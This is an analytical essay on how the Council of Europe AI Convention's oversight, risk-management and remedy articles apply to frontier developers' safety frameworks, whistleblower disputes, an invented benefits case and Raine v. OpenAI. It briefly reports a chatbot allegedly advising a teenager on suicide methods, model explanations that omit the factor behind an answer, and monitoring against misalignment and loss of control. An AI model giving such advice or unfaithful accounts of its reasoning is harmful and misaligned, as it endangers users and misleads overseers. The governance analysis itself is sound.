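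More specific reporting rules could help. In *STREAM* (2025), Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. A developer following it would state which threat a test relates to, give an example question, describe how it ran the test, and state what result would have indicated a dangerous ability or ruled one out. A Party could adopt such a standard as one of its measures under Article 8, though the Convention would not require it. For now, a reader who wants to know which result would stop a release has to look in the developer's safety framework.

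## Company safety frameworks set against the duties of oversight and risk management

Safety frameworks mostly describe their thresholds for stopping a release in words, without giving numerical test results. The company that wrote the thresholds also decides whether a model has reached one. A government that relied on such a framework to carry out the Convention would therefore have to provide much of the oversight itself.

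The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made in Seoul in May 2024, did much to shape the frameworks. Each company promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. Besides publishing their frameworks, the companies promised to share more sensitive details, as appropriate, with trusted parties such as their home governments. But each company chose its own thresholds, and the governments created no procedure for enforcing the promises.

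### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google promise

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and its system cards from autumn 2026 still use that version's risk categories and levels. Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

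| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3, September 2025 |
| Risks covered | Known and novel chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment |
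| What follows at a threshold | Safeguards that Anthropic plans for itself, and stricter ones that it recommends to the whole industry | Safeguards before release at the High level, and already during development at the Critical level | A review of the safety argument before release |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies |
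| Who outside learns of it | The public, through redacted reports, and sometimes outside reviewers | The public, through system cards | The public, through model reports, and government authorities if a material risk to public safety remains unmitigated |
| Who can change the policy | The board, in consultation with a trust | Company leadership, after the Safety Advisory Group's review | The company, after periodic reviews |

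The Anthropic, OpenAI and Google frameworks each have a threshold for models that help people with modest skills or resources make a weapon. Anthropic's threshold covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. OpenAI's High level covers models that give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google's first level covers models that help actors with low to medium resources, resulting in "additional expected harm at severe scale".

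OpenAI's fixed baseline is useful. If a company compared each new model with the best tools already on the market, every model could look like a small step even while the total help available to an attacker grew. Anthropic does something similar for novel weapons, comparing a model with a world that has only the best AI of 2023. The terms "significantly" and "meaningful" still leave a lot to judgement. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, although it tests for them at length.

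Under the current policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who elect directors, receive the report afterwards. They must approve it only if Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models.

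In earlier versions, the company also promised to notify a US government body when a model needed more than basic protections. The governance rules in version 3.4 do not include this promise. Unless a law requires earlier notice, a government might learn that a model has reached a threshold only when the public does.

Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026, and on 2 December its policy page still listed version 3.4 as current. Anthropic publishes the old versions with the changes marked, so readers can easily trace them, but no outside body can veto them.

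The biggest change came in February, when Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which it called a "voluntary framework". The company had previously committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, though the May 2025 version gave it some leeway. If it could not implement the required safeguards at once, it would reduce the interim risk to acceptable levels. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

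Anthropic's reason is that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies will set the pace of development. This could well be true, but it is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which made no exception for what competitors do. The other two companies' frameworks also allow competitors' conduct to affect their safeguards. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it must first confirm that the risk has changed and announce the adjustment publicly. Google warns that its adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

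### A threshold that Anthropic met

In November 2026 Anthropic decided that it had met its threshold for automated research. There are two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to AI's contribution to research and seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

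Doubling the pace of progress here means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double the pace, the gain would be about 81-fold, because each year's gain multiplies the last. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the pace of progress.

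*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the decision on 10 November in an amendment to its share prospectus, a document written for investors. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged in the system card that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the system card's judgment concerned only that model. The filing does not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them.

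Days before, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's public report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the review's findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

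At this threshold, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic alignment tests and better internal attempts to break its own safeguards. A full external review becomes compulsory when a Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. Since Anthropic has not concluded that any particular model crosses the threshold, it is unclear from the wording whether that duty now applies.

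The list does not include a pause. However, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The policy commits Anthropic to delay if it has a clear lead in developing such models, or if it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors have contained catastrophic risk. In other cases, Anthropic would only "strongly consider pausing". The November pause looks more like something the policy allowed than something it required.

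Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". A government that relied on Anthropic's policy would depend mostly on the company's willingness to hold a model back.

The policy has been better at exposing failures. It requires Anthropic to report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company disclosed in August that these filters had been off for 11 months of exchanges with contractors. Anthropic also downgraded a verdict from its own February report. A company under no such obligation might have kept quiet. But the policy sets no penalty for the lapse and gives no outside authority the power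 to investigate it.

### Oversight and risk management in the treaty

The Council of Europe's commentary on Article 8 lists many forms of oversight, including regulation, codes of practice, audits, certification and supervisory authorities (para. 63). It also lists "continuous monitoring of current developing capabilities", which describes the testing of frontier models quite well. Paragraph 65 encourages governments to ensure that people can oversee AI systems effectively throughout the systems' life. Paragraph 64 suggests protecting internal whistleblowers from retaliation when they report misconduct or report on whether AI companies' public statements are true, but only as "one option, in some cases".

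Article 16 sets out how a Party should manage risk. Apart from documentation and testing, its main elements are these:

- Article 16(1): the general duty to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks.
- Article 16(2)(a) to (e): attention to a system's context and intended use, to the severity and probability of impacts and, where appropriate, to the views of people whose rights are at stake, with monitoring and repeated assessment throughout the system's life.
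- Article 16(3): measures that seek to ensure that adverse impacts are adequately addressed.
- Article 16(4): an assessment of whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium, a ban or some other measure, if the Party considers them incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

A developer that estimates how severe a biological attack could be, and repeats its tests for each new model, is already doing some of the risk management that Article 16 calls for. The article's reference to intended use fits this risk awkwardly, since no developer intends its model to be used in an attack. But Article 16(1) covers the risks that AI systems pose, whether intended or not.

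Article 16(4) is the closest the treaty comes to a rule about stopping, but it is fairly weak. It applies to uses of AI, so a Party could comply without considering whether a company should stop training a model. Each Party decides for itself which uses are incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and what to do about them (para. 111). The drafters wanted governments to consider bans only for unacceptable risks, to check whether those risks can be mitigated, and to review any ban so they can reverse it if the risk falls (para. 112).

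Article 26 is stricter, because the independent bodies that oversee compliance must have enough powers, resources and expertise, including expertise in human rights as well as technology (para. 143). A Party can give the task to existing authorities, including a unit inside a government department if that unit is sufficiently distant from those it oversees (para. 142).

In the treaty text published by the Council of Europe (2024), the choice that Parties make about private companies concerns only Chapters II to VI. The oversight requirement in Article 26 is in Chapter VII, so a Party that opts for "other appropriate measures" still needs an independent body to check that it is addressing private-sector risks.

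### Could a company's policy count as a Party's measure?

If the United Kingdom ratified the Convention, it might cite Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as its way of addressing catastrophic risk from the country's best-known AI company. In support, it could point to the commentary's general latitude for voluntary measures and to paragraph 107, which lets a Party leave risk assessment to the relevant companies at the operational level. The British government could also say it helped bring the framework about, because it co-hosted the Seoul summit.

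The treaty's wording suggests that Google's framework alone would not count as a British measure. Under Article 16 "each Party shall adopt or maintain" measures, and the British government neither adopted Google's document nor controls whether Google maintains it. If Google dropped a threshold next year, the British measure would weaken without any decision by the government. The framework could be part of a measure only if the government also acted on it, and that action should include a plan for what to do if Google broke its own rules.

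Even then, much of Article 16 would remain uncovered. Google's framework deals with severe harms, not with those caused by something like an unfair hiring tool, so the government would need other measures for most of the risks the drafters had in mind, and for other developers, including those without a framework. Article 16(2)(c) also calls, where appropriate, for attention to the views of people whose rights are at stake, whereas companies mainly consult technical experts about their thresholds. The commentary counts outside technical experts and civil society among the relevant stakeholders (para. 108), so consulting outside experts partly meets this provision.

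Article 26 would be the hardest part to satisfy. The UK AI Security Institute has more technical expertise than almost any other public body in this field. But it has no statutory powers, tests models by agreement with the companies, and does not specialize in human rights. The United Kingdom could give the institute legal powers and pair it with a human rights body, since Article 26 allows more than one mechanism. Otherwise, the government would be relying on Google's reports about itself.

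Anthropic's arrangements for outside review show how far a company can go on its own, though it can end any of them by changing its policy. An organisation that reviews its Risk Reports must have no financial interest in Anthropic and should not depend on the company for its revenue. The trust must approve the choice of reviewer, and can request a review itself. Roughly once a year, Anthropic will also commission a third party to check whether the company has followed the policy's main procedures, though not whether the outcomes were good. Anthropic's August report also included a review by Claude of the company's misalignment assessment of Claude. These are sensible experiments, except perhaps Claude's review, which has limited value as independent evidence.

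### HUDERIA and the novice with a pathogen

The Council of Europe has its own method, HUDERIA, for the assessments that Article 16 describes. The name is short for the risk and impact assessment of AI systems from the point of view of human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The committee that negotiated the Convention adopted it as non-binding guidance in November 2024. Parties may use it, adapt it or choose another method.

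A developer with a capability threshold might run a trial like OpenAI's of January 2024 to test whether a general-purpose model helps a novice make a dangerous pathogen. If it concluded that the model gave significant help, it would apply the safeguards in its framework, such as filters on biology questions and stronger protection against theft of the model.

A team using HUDERIA would begin with a context-based risk analysis. It would collect facts about the model's purpose, design and expected use, look for features that make harm more likely, and list the rights that the model could affect. It would then decide whether the risk justified a full assessment. The team would struggle to define the purpose of a general-purpose model but could readily identify the rights at stake. A pathogen made with the model's help would threaten the right to life, and that risk alone should be enough to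 justify a full assessment.

The second step is stakeholder engagement, in which the team works out who could be affected, particularly people in vulnerable positions, and how to involve them. Almost anyone could be a victim of an engineered pathogen, so the team might consult public health agencies and groups representing people with weak immune systems. It should also talk to biologists, because a filter could block their legitimate questions. A developer can measure how much a model helps a novice without speaking to any of these people.

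The third step is the risk and impact assessment itself, in which the team rates each possible harm by its scale, scope, reversibility and probability. Scale is how seriously the harm would affect people, and scope is how many people it would reach. A pandemic would get the worst possible rating on both, and its deaths would be irreversible, so HUDERIA's ratings can capture the severity of a catastrophe. Probability is harder to rate, because the method includes no experiment to test whether the model would really help an attacker. The team would have to use the developer's results, then estimate how many people might attempt an attack and how often the safeguards would fail.

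The last step is a mitigation plan. The team should first try to avoid the harm, then reduce it, and only after that restore people's position or compensate them. It should also plan how affected people could obtain a remedy. For a pathogen, nearly all the useful measures are those that avoid or reduce harm. The HUDERIA plan and the developer's framework might include the same filters, but the HUDERIA team would also assess how the filters affected legitimate researchers and consider whether those researchers needed a way to appeal. It would repeat the assessment when the model or its circumstances changed.

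The two methods could reach different answers about the same model. If participants in the trial did no better with the model than with the internet alone, the model would fall below the threshold, and the developer could release it without the extra safeguards. A HUDERIA team could accept that result and still recommend safeguards, because the harm would be so large and the test might have missed something. But HUDERIA sets no fixed point at which a company must act, so a team under commercial pressure could rate the probability of harm as low and take no further action. A government would get more from using both methods, with the threshold test supplying evidence for the third step.

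### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside oversight of a frontier developer depends heavily on what its staff are free to say. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute that partly concerned contact with METR. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) reports both sides.

OpenAI announced the dismissals on 9 October, citing a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three also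 said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety within the company.

Both accounts could be partly right. A company has good reason to protect the details of its models and safeguards, and someone whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share too much. A company can also enforce a real confidentiality rule selectively against inconvenient people. Deciding between these possibilities would require the messages, the policy and evidence of how OpenAI had treated similar cases. An independent body with legal powers could demand all three, but the public has only the two accounts.

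The Convention would not have settled the matter even if the United States were a Party. Article 8 does not mention whistleblowers, and a Party could decline the option in paragraph 64. That paragraph refers to a 2014 Committee of Ministers recommendation on protecting whistleblowers, which covers private-sector employees and three main channels: reports within the organisation, reports to public authorities, and disclosure to the public. METR is a private nonprofit, so talking to it does not clearly fall under any of them. Korbak's account also describes ordinary work with an evaluator, which a law for people who expose wrongdoing might not protect.

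European states have firmer obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Heinisch v. Germany* (2011), an employer had dismissed a nurse after she filed a criminal complaint about poor care in a nursing home. The European Court of Human Rights held that the German courts had violated her freedom of expression by upholding the dismissal. It weighed the public interest in the information, her motives, the other channels open to her, the damage to the employer and the severity of the sanction. A European judge could apply the same factors to a safety researcher, but OpenAI is based in California, where the Convention does not apply.

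Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, employees can report possible violations through an internal procedure, and the company promises to investigate. Anthropic promises to protect staff who report breaches of its policy, and to give them at least one recipient who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. It also rules out agreements that would stop employees from raising safety concerns in public. But these rules would be of little help in a dispute over confidential information shared with an outside evaluator, because the employer would still decide whether the employee had shared too much. A Party that wanted evaluators to provide real oversight could require companies to agree in advance on what staff may share with evaluators, and could let an independent body decide disputes.

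### Auditors by December, standards by January

The US government is trying a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, whose administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that six of the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

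If the United States were a Party, the Accord would more plausibly count as a "measure" than any company's framework, because the government negotiated it and set the deadlines. It would still fall short of Article 26 because the companies choose and hire the auditors, and an auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. Oddly, the companies must also hire auditors a month before the standards are due. The auditors could use that month to prepare, but a company might also choose an auditor whose approach suits it and then argue that the standards should follow existing practice.

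Outside researchers have tried to define good practice. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates companies' risk management. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33% and Google DeepMind 20%. Lily Stelling and colleagues set out a detailed version of the method in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025). They drew 65 criteria from risk management in other safety-critical industries and applied them to 12 companies' frameworks. The criteria cover four areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance.

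The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company could reach 52% by adopting the best practices already in the frameworks, so companies could close much of the shortfall without new science. Companies generally did not quantify the risk they would tolerate or specify the point at which they would pause development. Both omissions would make it hard for an auditor, or an independent body under Article 26, to find that a company had broken its own rules.

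The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, grades companies more broadly. For the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, independent experts reviewed eight companies against 35 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or D−. The institute's campaigning is a reason for some caution about the grades, although outside experts assigned them.

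All of these grades predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy. Anthropic's 35% was for the earlier version, which still contained the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

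## A person affected by an AI system: notice, information and complaint

Safety frameworks and the auditors who check them deal with what a model might do to the public at large. Articles 9, 14 and 15 of the Convention focus on an individual whom an AI system has already harmed or who is talking to one without knowing it. That person mostly needs records of a single decision or conversation, which a developer's system card does not contain.

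### Who answers for the harm

Article 9 requires each Party to have measures that make someone accountable and responsible for harm caused by AI. The Council of Europe says in its commentary that the people and organisations behind an AI system should have to answer for its adverse effects (para. 66). A Party can achieve this through civil or criminal liability, administrative procedures, or specific duties for those who operate a system. Responsibility should be clear enough for someone to trace a decision to a particular person or organisation (para. 68).

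The negotiators strengthened this article by dropping the word "seek" from a draft that the Council of Europe published in December 2023, under which the measures might only have had to "seek to ensure" accountability. But they also weakened it by removing "legal liability", which the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft* (2023) had listed next to accountability and responsibility. Stoyanova finds it unclear why the article keeps both of the other terms, since lawyers usually associate accountability with broader and vaguer mechanisms. A Party can probably comply without creating new grounds for a lawsuit, as long as its existing law makes somebody answerable.

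### Remedies, information and complaints in Article 14

Article 14 has four parts:

- Article 14(1): Parties must make accessible and effective remedies available for human rights violations that result from AI activities.
- Article 14(2)(a): someone must document relevant information about systems that could "significantly affect human rights", and about their use. Authorised bodies must receive it, and so must affected persons "where appropriate and applicable".
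- Article 14(2)(b): the information must be sufficient for affected persons to contest decisions that a system made or "substantially informed" and, where relevant and appropriate, the use of the system itself.
- Article 14(2)(c): the persons concerned must have an effective possibility of complaining to competent authorities.

Article 14(1) requires a Party to provide remedies only "to the extent remedies are required by its international obligations", and in a way that fits its own legal system. For a European state, the main such obligation is Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees an effective remedy. For Canada or Japan, it is Article 2 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Article 14(1) therefore prevents a government from treating AI as an exception to these obligations, but does not add remedies beyond those human rights law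 already requires.

The phrase "violations of human rights" also has its established legal meaning here (para. 98), which concerns the conduct of states. When a company's chatbot harms someone, there is a violation only if the state failed in one of its own duties, such as its positive obligation to protect life. The victim may well be able to sue the company for damages, but Article 14(1) requires the state to allow such a claim only where human rights law already requires it.

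According to paragraphs 96 and 97, people may not realise that an AI system has affected their rights, or may lack the information to do anything about it. Affected people should therefore receive information that is clear, suits the context and is usable in proceedings (para. 99). The same paragraph allows exceptions for public order, security and other important public interests.

Stoyanova asks who decides whether an effect is significant, whether information is sufficient, and whether a system substantially informed a decision. The commentary leaves each Party to decide what counts as a significant effect and when a system has substantially informed a decision (paras. 101 and 102). A court could at least test whether information was sufficient by asking whether the person had been able to use it.

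According to the commentary, the competent authority for complaints could be the oversight mechanism "referred to in Article 25" (para. 100). This looks like a mistake, since Article 25 covers international cooperation and Article 26 covers oversight. The reference may be left over from the July 2023 draft, in which the oversight article was number 25. Paragraph 100 also allows for complaints by public interest organisations, if national law permits them.

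### Safeguards and notice in Article 15

Article 15(1) requires effective procedural guarantees, in accordance with existing law, for people affected by an AI system that "significantly impacts upon the enjoyment of human rights". The commentary gives human oversight as an example, including having a person review a decision before or after it takes effect (para. 103). Reviewers should have the competence, training and authority the role requires. Where appropriate, the system should also have built-in limits that it cannot override.

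Article 15(2) requires each Party to "seek to ensure that, as appropriate for the context," people interacting with an AI system are told that they are not dealing with a human. "Seek to ensure" requires a genuine effort but does not guarantee a result, and "as appropriate for the context" permits exceptions. The drafters thought that a chatbot on a government website would probably require notice (para. 104). They did not intend to require it where the use of AI is obvious, or where notice would defeat the purpose of using the system, as in some police work.

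Stoyanova considers this paragraph weak because a government can argue that notice is inappropriate in some contexts, and a person who does not know about a system cannot challenge it. The paragraph also leaves out people who never interact with a system, including many of those with the most at stake.

### An invented case: a refused benefit

Elena, an invented claimant, applies for a disability benefit in an invented state that has ratified the Convention, which is in force. The official handling her claim uploads her medical file to an assistant that a contractor has built on a frontier model. The assistant summarises the file and suggests a refusal because Elena could do desk work. The official agrees and signs. The letter to Elena gives desk work as the reason and does not mention the assistant.

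The state's choice about private companies makes no difference, because a public authority made the decision and the contractor works on its behalf. Article 15(2) does not help Elena, since she never interacted with the assistant. To find out about the assistant, she has to rely on Article 14(2)(a) and perhaps Article 8, since the commentary says transparency should include telling people how far automation contributed to consequential decisions (para. 58).

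The assistant probably meets the threshold in Article 14(2)(a). It helps decide whether disabled people have an income, and the drafters named welfare benefits among the uses of AI that could lead to human rights violations. A wrong refusal does not automatically violate human rights, but the European Court of Human Rights treats many benefits as property and applies the right to a fair hearing to disputes about them. The article also covers the "relevant usage" of a system, so what the official did with the assistant matters even if the agency bought it as a general office tool and officials mostly use it to draft emails.

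Article 14 requires the state to ensure that records are kept, but does not specify who must keep them. The agency is best placed to log the date, the model version, the files the official uploaded, the assistant's answer and the official's own reasons. The contractor would hold the standing instructions that shape every answer, and the developer would hold the model's technical documentation. If the agency keeps no log, asking the assistant months later to explain its answer cannot replace one. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) showed that a model's written explanation can omit the factor that changed its answer.

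National law would also determine which bodies may see the records. A benefits tribunal, an ombudsman, the data protection authority and the Article 26 mechanism are obvious candidates. Elena gets the information only "where appropriate and applicable", though telling a claimant how the agency handled her own file seems appropriate.

The official may then say that she read the whole file and would have refused the claim anyway. If that is true, the assistant did not "substantially inform" the decision, and Article 14(2)(b) does not apply. A log showing that she signed two minutes after receiving the summary would be evidence against her account. The EU's Court of Justice faced a similar problem under data protection law in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023). It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score in deciding whether to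 lend. Elena's state could adopt a similar test for "substantially informed" but would not have to.

Suppose the tribunal obtains the log and gives it to Elena. She sees that the official uploaded only nine of her ten medical reports. The missing one is from a specialist who wrote that she cannot sit for more than twenty minutes. She can now contest the refusal effectively, even though she knows nothing about how the model works. If she wanted to argue that the agency should not use a general-purpose model for medical files at all, she would need more information, such as the model's error rate on similar files.

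Elena should appeal to the tribunal, which can overturn the refusal and order the agency to pay what it owes her. She could also complain to the data protection authority or the Article 26 mechanism about how the agency uses the assistant. A finding that the agency keeps poor records would not be an adequate remedy by itself, because the commentary requires that a remedy be able to put the situation right directly (para. 98). She could also argue under Article 15(1) that the official's review was not real oversight, since a human signature on the letter provides little protection if officials approve nearly every suggestion within minutes.

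Would the developer's system card help her? The table shows what she might want to know and where she could find it.

| What Elena wants to know | Who has the information | In the system card? | Covered by Article 14? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the official used AI | The agency | No | Yes, where disclosure is "appropriate and applicable" |
| Which files and instructions the assistant received | The agency and the contractor | No | Yes, if AI "substantially informed" the refusal |
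| What the assistant suggested | The agency | No | Yes, on the same condition |
| How often it misreads medical files like hers | The agency, if it ran tests | No, only general test results | Possibly, if she contests the use of the system |
| The model's known weaknesses | The developer | Partly | Possibly, for the same purpose |
| Whether the model could help someone make a pathogen | The developer | Yes, at length | No, because it has no bearing on her claim |

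The card might support an argument that the agency should have been more careful, for example if it reported that the model overlooks details in long documents. But Elena could not use it to show that the model overlooked details in her case.

Some courts have reached similar results without the Convention. Stoyanova cites the Dutch case about SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud, as an example of innovation by national courts. In 2020 a court in The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system assessed people's risk of fraud. Civil society groups were among those who brought the case, so it did not depend on one claimant discovering what had happened to her.

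### The rights that individuals lost

Elena would have had a simpler case under the *Revised Zero Draft* of January 2023, whose Article 20 provided for "a right to human review" of decisions affecting human rights where an AI system had made or substantially informed them. It also provided for a right to know about an AI system and, where appropriate, the option of dealing with a human in addition or instead. States could restrict these rights only by law, and only where necessary and proportionate in a democratic society.

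The right to human review had disappeared by July 2023, when the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) provided for unspecified "effective procedural guarantees" instead. The draft kept the right to know, unless the use of AI was obvious, and the option of a human alternative. By December, the right to know had become a duty on states to ensure notice, and the human alternative was gone. The words "seek to" and "as appropriate for the context" appeared in square brackets because the negotiators had not yet agreed on them, but both phrases were included in the treaty.

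The phrase "as appropriate for the context" in the final text is broader than the exception it replaced. Under the July draft, a government could justify not telling people they were dealing with AI only by showing that they would realise it anyway, while the final text allows other reasons. Human review now appears only in paragraph 103 of the commentary, as one example of a procedural guarantee, so a Party could argue that it had chosen a different one.

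Individuals also gained a provision on complaints to an authority, which neither the January nor the July draft mentioned. The clause that became Article 14(2)(c) appeared in brackets in the December draft, and the final text includes it without any reference to what is "appropriate".

### Does "significant" create two tiers of harm?

Stoyanova's main criticism of these articles is that the word "significantly" creates two tiers of human rights harm, normal and significant, a distinction that human rights law generally does not make. A person is entitled to a remedy with procedural guarantees after any interference with an interest that a right protects, whether minor or serious, though a more serious interference may call for stronger guarantees. She is most concerned about the right to private life, which covers many small intrusions because courts interpret it generously.

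The drafters anticipated part of this criticism. According to paragraph 101, systems without a significant effect are exempt only from the "specific new obligations". Article 14(1), on remedies, has no such threshold. Article 21 adds that nothing in the Convention limits rights people already have under national law or other treaties. On this reading, someone who suffers a minor violation keeps every existing remedy but does not get some of the additional help.

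Article 21 preserves people's right to complain, which is a good answer to any claim that the treaty takes remedies away. It does less for a person with a minor complaint, because the additional help is largely information, which Article 21 does not provide. People who do not know that an AI system was involved may never use the remedies they have.

Article 14(2)(a) is more favourable than either side suggests, though. It covers systems that could significantly affect human rights, regardless of how badly they affected a particular person. If Elena had lost one week's payment instead of her whole benefit, the agency's assistant would still meet that threshold, and the state would still have to ensure that someone documented its use. The two tiers are clearer in Article 15(1), which depends on a system's actual impact.

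### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that his parents sued OpenAI on 26 August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. They allege that the chatbot advised him on methods and offered to help draft a suicide note, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

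The case has moved slowly, and the allegations remain unproven. At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI, including this one, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The lawsuits all allege that GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, is a defective product, according to the *Case Update* from Tech Justice Law, one of the organisations representing the Raines. In August the court was still settling which lawyers would lead for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

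OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4o in August 2024. It covered the company's catastrophic-risk evaluations and the risks of the new voice mode, and briefly discussed the possibility that users would become emotionally reliant on the model. A parent could not have learned from it how ChatGPT would behave over months of conversation with a suicidal teenager.

The Raines found their son Adam's conversations with ChatGPT on his phone, and the public learned about them from the lawsuit. According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation technology flagged 377 messages for self-harm. The parents allege that OpenAI could have blocked such conversations, as it blocked requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to. In its formal response in November 2025, OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. Each side selected its figure from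 logs that the public cannot read in full.

OpenAI also disclosed more voluntarily. In a post on the day of the lawsuit, it acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Two months later, it estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The timing suggests that the lawsuit and its publicity influenced these disclosures. The estimate does not appear to reveal trade secrets or help attackers, so OpenAI could have published one earlier.

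If the United States had been a Party and applied the Convention's chapters to companies, Article 14 would have added something, though perhaps less than the Raines would have hoped. Someone would have had to document the uses of ChatGPT that could significantly affect the right to life, and an authorised body would have had access to that information. The family could have complained to an authority without first finding a lawyer. But the clause on contesting decisions fits their case poorly, because ChatGPT made no decision about Adam. They would have had to contest the use of the system itself, which Article 14 supports only "where relevant and appropriate".

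American litigation can produce more information than that. In discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, claimants can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. Courts can also act quickly. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, the judge ordered the company to give her lawyers his chat logs by 17 April, eight days after she filed the suit. It is far from clear that a national law based on Article 14 would let her obtain those logs, given his right to privacy.

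Discovery helps only people who already suspect a system and can bring a case. Public authorities can fill some of that gap. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Two days later, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits on behalf of individuals and families, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. Attorneys general do not need to wait for each affected person to find out what happened, and in that respect they resemble the authorities that Article 14(2)(c) refers to.

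### Notice under the EU's AI Act

The EU has a much firmer rule on notice than Article 15(2) of the Convention. Under Article 50(1) of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The information must be clear and given no later than the first interaction (Article 50(5)). A company that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

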